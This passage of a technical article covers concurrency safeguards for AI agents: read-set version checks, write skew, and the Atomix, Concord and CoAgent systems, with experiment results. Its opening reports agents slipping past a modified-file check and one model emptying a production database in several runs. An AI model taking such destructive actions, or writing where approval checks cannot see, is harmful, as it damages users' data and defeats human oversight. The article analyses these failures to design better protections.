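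Comparison runs without the change never produced a wrong value. With only twelve runs, though, a score of 10 is compatible with any true rate from about 52% to 98%. The models also failed on different tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Claude Code's check for modified files was not triggered in the login test because the agent read one file ("config.py") and wrote another ("prod_settings.py"). In the reset test, the software around the model received only the command "./reset_db.sh". A person asked to approve that command would have seen the same text whether it would empty the test database or the production one.

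Sonnet avoided the fault with the secret key by never copying it. In eight runs, it wrote a script that loads the key from its source each time it runs, so the script uses the new key after a replacement. In the other four, it proposed this and asked before writing anything. The production settings could have imported the login requirement from "config.py" in the same way.

Reading at the moment of use keeps a value current, but it doesn't update the agent's reason for acting. The reset script used the current setting, "prod", but the agent had run it in the belief that the setting was still "dev". A safer script would make the agent state that belief:

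```
./reset_db.sh --expect dev
```

The script would load the configuration once, compare it with "dev" and stop if they differ. This is close to a conditional write, except that the script checks the configuration file rather than the data it erases. Loading the configuration again before the deletion would bring the race back.

In the five runs where Opus emptied the production database, it noticed afterwards and restored the data from Git. It could do so only because the simulated database was a text file that Git tracked.

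### Read sets

The general remedy is to check everything the agent read. A write's read set is the set of resources whose contents the agent read before deciding on that write. For the production settings, it includes "config.py". Let $v_{\text{read}}(r)$ be the version of resource *r* that the agent read, and $v_{\text{now}}(r)$ its version at the moment of the write. The stricter form of version binding is then

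$$\text{allow}(w) \iff \forall\, r \in \text{reads}(w):\ v_{\text{now}}(r) = v_{\text{read}}(r)$$

The system must compare all the versions and make the change in one indivisible step, much as Kung and Robinson's method validates a database transaction. This rule would have saved the customer's only lamp in the earlier example, because order 1042 had changed since the agent read it.

Taking all the readings at one instant does not replace this check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a preprint about conflicts between agents, shows this with a small example that a program found by searching the possible sequences of events. One agent reads an empty cell, another fills it, and the first then writes as if it were still empty. The first agent's reading was correct when it was made, but the write is safe only if the reading is still correct when the agent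 writes.

Search results belong in the read set too. In the Kubernetes example, agent A's list of faulty services went out of date when agent B added a trial copy with the same fault. The list needs a version that changes whenever a service appears or disappears. Then the check would have rejected A's repair, and a new search would have found the faulty copy. An agent that books a flight after finding no existing booking needs the same protection, because there is no booking record whose version it could check.

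### Write skew

Two agents can jointly break a rule even if each one follows it. Suppose a shop has two warehouses, North and South, and at least one must always accept returns. Agent A is arranging repairs at North, and agent B is arranging a stock count at South.

| Step | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A reads both records | open, version 4 | open, version 9 |
| Agent B reads both records | open, version 4 | open, version 9 |
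| Agent A closes North, expecting version 4 | closed, version 5 | open, version 9 |
| Agent B closes South, expecting version 9 | closed, version 5 | closed, version 10 |

Each agent checked that the other warehouse was open before closing its own. Each write carried the correct version of the record it changed, so ordinary version binding allowed both writes. The shop now has nowhere to receive returns. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have found the first agent's warehouse closed and left its own open.

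Database engineers call this write skew. It differs from a lost update because neither write erases the other. In the Kubernetes case, too, the agents wrote to different objects, and each changed something the other had relied on.

The read-set rule stops agent B from closing South. Agent B's read set contains North at version 4, but North is now at version 5, so the system refuses the write. Agent B then reads both records again and can postpone the stock count.

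The check has to cover both records at once even if the agents act at nearly the same moment. A condition on North inside the update to South would not be enough under PostgreSQL's "read committed" setting. Both updates could start before either commits, and each would then find the other warehouse open. Neither would wait for the other, because they change different rows. Locking both rows solves this:

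```
BEGIN;
SELECT id, version FROM warehouses
WHERE id IN ('north', 'south') ORDER BY id FOR UPDATE;
-- the application stops here unless north is at 4 and south at 9
UPDATE warehouses SET status = 'closed', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'south';
COMMIT;
```

The agent that gets the locks first makes its change, and the other then sees the new version. Taking the locks in the same order prevents the agents from each holding one row while waiting for the row the other holds.

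The shop could also store the number of open warehouses in a single record. Each closure would have to lower that number in the same transaction, and could go ahead only if the number was above one. Both agents would write to the same record, so an ordinary conditional write would catch the conflict. For this to work, someone must have identified the rule in advance, whereas the read-set check works even for rules that nobody has written down.

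### The price of a large read set

The drawback of the read-set rule is that every additional reading gives the system another reason to refuse. If the agent has read *n* resources that each change independently at an average rate λ, and it takes time *g* to finish its work, the chance formula for one resource becomes

$$P(\text{refusal}) = 1 - e^{-n\lambda g}$$

If an agent reads 20 resources that each change once an hour and works for three minutes before writing, the exponent is 20 × 1 × 0.05 = 1, and the system refuses about 63% of writes. It would refuse about 5% with one such resource and about 95% with 60.

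Most of these refusals may be unnecessary. Suppose one change in ten invalidates the write. About 10 out of 100 writes would then be unsafe, but the rule would refuse 63. If the agent repeats all three minutes of work after each refusal, it needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or about eight minutes.

Twenty resources is not many for an agent to read. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read far more than they use, because they search entire code repositories and list every object in a part of a cluster. By contrast, a conventional program reads the records its programmer selected.

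How much a refused write matters depends on how much work the agent has to repeat. In Khan's high-contention tests with gpt-4o-mini, each refusal led to about one extra model response, and the total number of extra responses rose in proportion to the number of refusals. Repeating one response is tolerable, but restarting an hour-long task wastes much more work.

### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a preprint, describe software that applies the read-set rule at the point where agents call tools. It groups related calls into a transaction, and a small adapter for each tool tells it which resources a call reads or changes. In the lamp example, it would work like this:

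1. Atomix keeps a counter for each resource. When the agent reads orders 1042 and 1043, Atomix records their counters, say 3 and 1.
2. The agent requests the cancellation of order 1043, and the adapter names that order as the resource the call will change.
3. When all the agent's calls have returned, Atomix seals the transaction, so the agent can add no more readings or writes to it.
4. Atomix waits until earlier transactions that involve either order have finished.
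5. It compares the recorded counters with the current ones. If another agent has moved the lamp, order 1042's counter is now 4. Atomix abandons the transaction and schedules a new attempt.
6. If both counters match, Atomix makes the transaction final and adds one to the counter for order 1043.

Bad writes can still reach the external system with this order of events. Atomix holds back emails and other irreversible actions until the last step, but it lets reversible calls run as soon as the agent makes them. If it classes a cancellation as reversible, the shop's database could show order 1043 as cancelled until step 5 fails and Atomix restores the order. Another program could act on the wrong status in the meantime.

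Mohammadi and colleagues tested the comparison in step 5 with four agents that tried to cancel the same order or change its address, with an artificial pause for planning. In 100 runs, Atomix had no conflicting writes. Without the comparison, it averaged 4.87 per run, about as many as with no coordination. A simpler guard that only rechecked what the agent had read also had no conflicting writes. The comparison therefore seems to account for the lack of conflicts in this test, while the rest of Atomix serves other purposes, such as holding back emails.

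Atomix raises its counters only when a transaction commits through it. This leaves a serious gap if other people and programs use the same system. Suppose an agent reads order 1042 when its counter is 3, and the warehouse then ships the parcel using its own software. The counter is still 3, so Atomix finds no conflict and allows the cancellation. Mohammadi and colleagues say that Atomix's protection does not cover calls that bypass its adapters, and their experiments do not include such changes.

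An adapter could close part of this gap by recording the shop's own version token, which changes whenever anyone edits the order, and sending it with the write. This protects the order being changed. For a resource that the agent only read, the adapter can fetch the current version just before the write, but the resource could still change in the short interval between the two steps unless it shares a database with the order.

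Atomix also depends on its adapters to correctly name the resources each tool touches. In one test, adapters that named too few resources let through 66 violations in 200 trials, while adapters that named too many let none through. Naming too many makes unrelated transactions wait for each other, but it is safer when a programmer is unsure what a tool touches.

### Concord: correcting the context

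Refusing a write is a late remedy, because the agent has already spent its time on outdated information. Liu and colleagues, whose definition of a stale observation appears earlier, built a system called Concord that corrects the agent's context before the model runs again:

- **Register.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, the source's version and, for a file, the range of lines the agent saw.
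- **Invalidate.** When a source changes, Concord finds every tool result that came from it. An edit elsewhere in the file doesn't count if it misses the lines the agent saw.
- **Reconcile.** If the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

The test used 40 questions that require facts from several documents. A program changed a fact in the documents before the agent read them. It restored the original right after the agent's read, so the agent's context still contained the wrong version. The table shows how many final answers matched the restored documents.

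| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Tool that shows the differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models also got 40 when nobody altered the documents, so the questions were not too hard. Concord used about 46% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the tool that shows differences. That tool required extra calls, and the agent could not answer until it had looked at the latest changes.

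The alert failed mainly when the agent did not act on it. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of 22 where it did not. An alert that names a changed file leaves the old contents in the context, and the model may use them.

These results come from agents that could search, read and answer but had no tool for changing anything. An agent with a corrected context should propose fewer bad writes, but the experiment doesn't measure how many fewer. A source can also change after the correction and before the write takes effect, so Concord doesn't replace a conditional write.

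Concord was also certain to detect every change in the test, because the edits all went through the one tool it monitored. Changes made elsewhere need another form of detection, and regular polling can miss a value that changes briefly and then reverts. Concord also doesn't correct the agent's own plans and summaries, so a plan that contains "orders of 60 don't qualify for free shipping" would keep that sentence even after Concord had corrected the threshold.

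A write can carry a current version token even if the model is still following its old plan. This could happen when Concord puts new text into the context and a policy layer records the new version as read because the model will receive it. The policy layer would be safer if it accepted the new token only for writes that the model proposes after the new text is added, though even this doesn't ensure that the model has reconsidered its plan.

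### CoAgent: notifying the agent and repairing its work

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, also notifies agents of changes, but it covers their writes as well. It aims for serializability, meaning that agents working at the same time produce a result they could have produced by working one after another.

CoAgent ranks the agents in order of precedence when they start, then lets them all run at once. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later-ranked agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked one, applies the earlier-ranked one and then repeats the other. An irreversible action, such as a payment, waits until every earlier-ranked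 agent has finished.

Notices go in only one direction because agents that notify each other might never stop. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. Agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both write 4. If each then learns of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on. If A ranks first, it sets *x* to 4 and ignores B's changes. B learns that *x* is 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if A had finished before B began.

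Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with other methods on ten pairs of tasks that they designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair. One paired the repair of faulty services with the trial copy.

| Method | Time for the faulty-service pair | Result for that pair | Average speed over all ten pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | wrong | about 1.5 |
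| Locks | 53.1 s | correct | 1.04 |
| Check the read set, restart on conflict | 63.7 s | correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct | 1.4 |

Restarting was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. In the faulty-service run, agent B first surveyed the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs fell within B's read set, and B discarded about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, B learned which image had changed and corrected the copy with one call.

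Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate was about 5 percentage points lower than when agents worked in turn, because in 5 of 100 trials the model misjudged whether a notice it received mattered. The trials used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and a stronger one might do better. But a read-set check would have refused the write in those 5 trials without relying on the model's judgment, so CoAgent accepts some errors of judgment in exchange for speed. CoAgent also requires every agent to use its registered tools, so, like Atomix, it has no protection against changes the warehouse makes in its own software.

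### Anomalies among several agents

A read-set check does not prevent every problem between agents. Khan precisely defines four anomalies, and treats split views separately because they arise only when a system keeps several copies of its data. The last column of the table applies the read-set rule to each anomaly.

| Anomaly | What happens | Does the read-set rule stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value after the first agent reads it and before the first agent writes | Yes |
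| Phantom tool | Someone removes a tool after the agent has planned to use it | Yes, if the list of tools counts as a reading |
| Causal cascade | An agent relies on a write that the system later undoes | Only if the undoing comes before the agent's own write |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's writes take effect in a different order from the one it intended | No |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from different copies | Only if the check uses the authoritative state |

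For stale generation, let agent *i* read a cell and write later, while agent *j* writes to the same cell. The anomaly occurs if

$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{write}_i \;\land\; \text{value read by } i \neq \text{value written by } j$$

A check at the moment of the write is sometimes too early, as in a causal cascade. Suppose one agent adds a 30-euro refund to a customer's credit of 50 euros, and a second agent reads the balance of 80 and approves a purchase for 70. The system then reverses the refund because the return was invalid. The balance was accurate when the second agent acted, so no check at that moment could have found a problem. The system would have to delay the purchase until the refund was final, or reverse both.

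How often such conflicts occur depends heavily on how the agents share data. Khan ran a detector for stale generation on 600 recorded runs from a public collection of 1,242, those his software could convert to the required format, and found no cases. Few of those runs had agents that read and changed shared data. In a separate test, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace that each could edit, and stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. It occurred in none of the 500 sessions that used five designs without a shared workspace. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by letting only one agent change each piece of data, though people and other programs can still change it.

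### Which readings influenced the decision

The read-set rule treats everything the agent has read as a reason for its write. If the model used only 3 of the 20 resources and the system could check just those, the refusal rate would drop from 63% to about 14%. However, no one has a reliable way to identify which readings a model used.

A database can list the rows that a query used because the query defines which rows to read. A language model processes its whole context at once and doesn't produce such a list. The policy layer could prompt the model to list the facts it relied on, but the model may leave one out. In the ATR experiment described earlier, almost every missing link between a fact and a decision let an unsafe write through.

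Khan tried to measure influence by experiment. He gave an agent the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one, and recorded whether its decision changed. In a controlled task in which the agent set a ticket's priority, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. He then repeated the procedure on conflicts from recorded sessions, where the agent had read a cell before anyone had filled it:

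| Agent's job | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewing a shared document | 43 of 43 |
| Resolving a ticket with a priority | 18 of 33 |
| Writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

The reviewer needed the document, so its review always changed when the document was missing. The agent that wrote definitions didn't need what it had read, and the agent that resolved tickets could often work from the ticket's text without the priority. A version check would have treated all these cases alike. The figures for free-text decisions are less certain than those for ticket priorities because another language model judged whether the decisions differed.

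A policy layer could use the same procedure as a guard. When something in the read set changes, the layer would give the model the new values and ask for the decision again. If the model proposes the same write, the system would send it with the new version tokens. This requires one model response instead of a complete restart. But a model can respond differently to identical input, so a matching proposal is weaker evidence than a tested condition. The layer should supply all the changed values together, because two changes may matter only in combination.

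Any such method needs a complete list of readings, and tools don't always supply one. Lyu and colleagues cite a system called S-Bus, which reconstructs read sets from agents' web traffic. It missed 74% of the reads on a set of coding tasks. Facts can also reach a model through a user's message, a subagent's report or a summary of an earlier conversation. A summary's read set should include the read sets of everything that went into it, but after a few summaries that set may cover most of what the agent has seen, and the system would refuse nearly every write.

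Some writes contain text that shows which earlier reading they depend on. If the agent puts a long, distinctive value into a new file, the policy layer can search earlier tool results for the same text, find the source and read it again. In Rapoport's tests, this could have caught the old secret key and the old database host. It would not have worked for the login setting, because the copied value was the word "False", which can appear in almost any code file.
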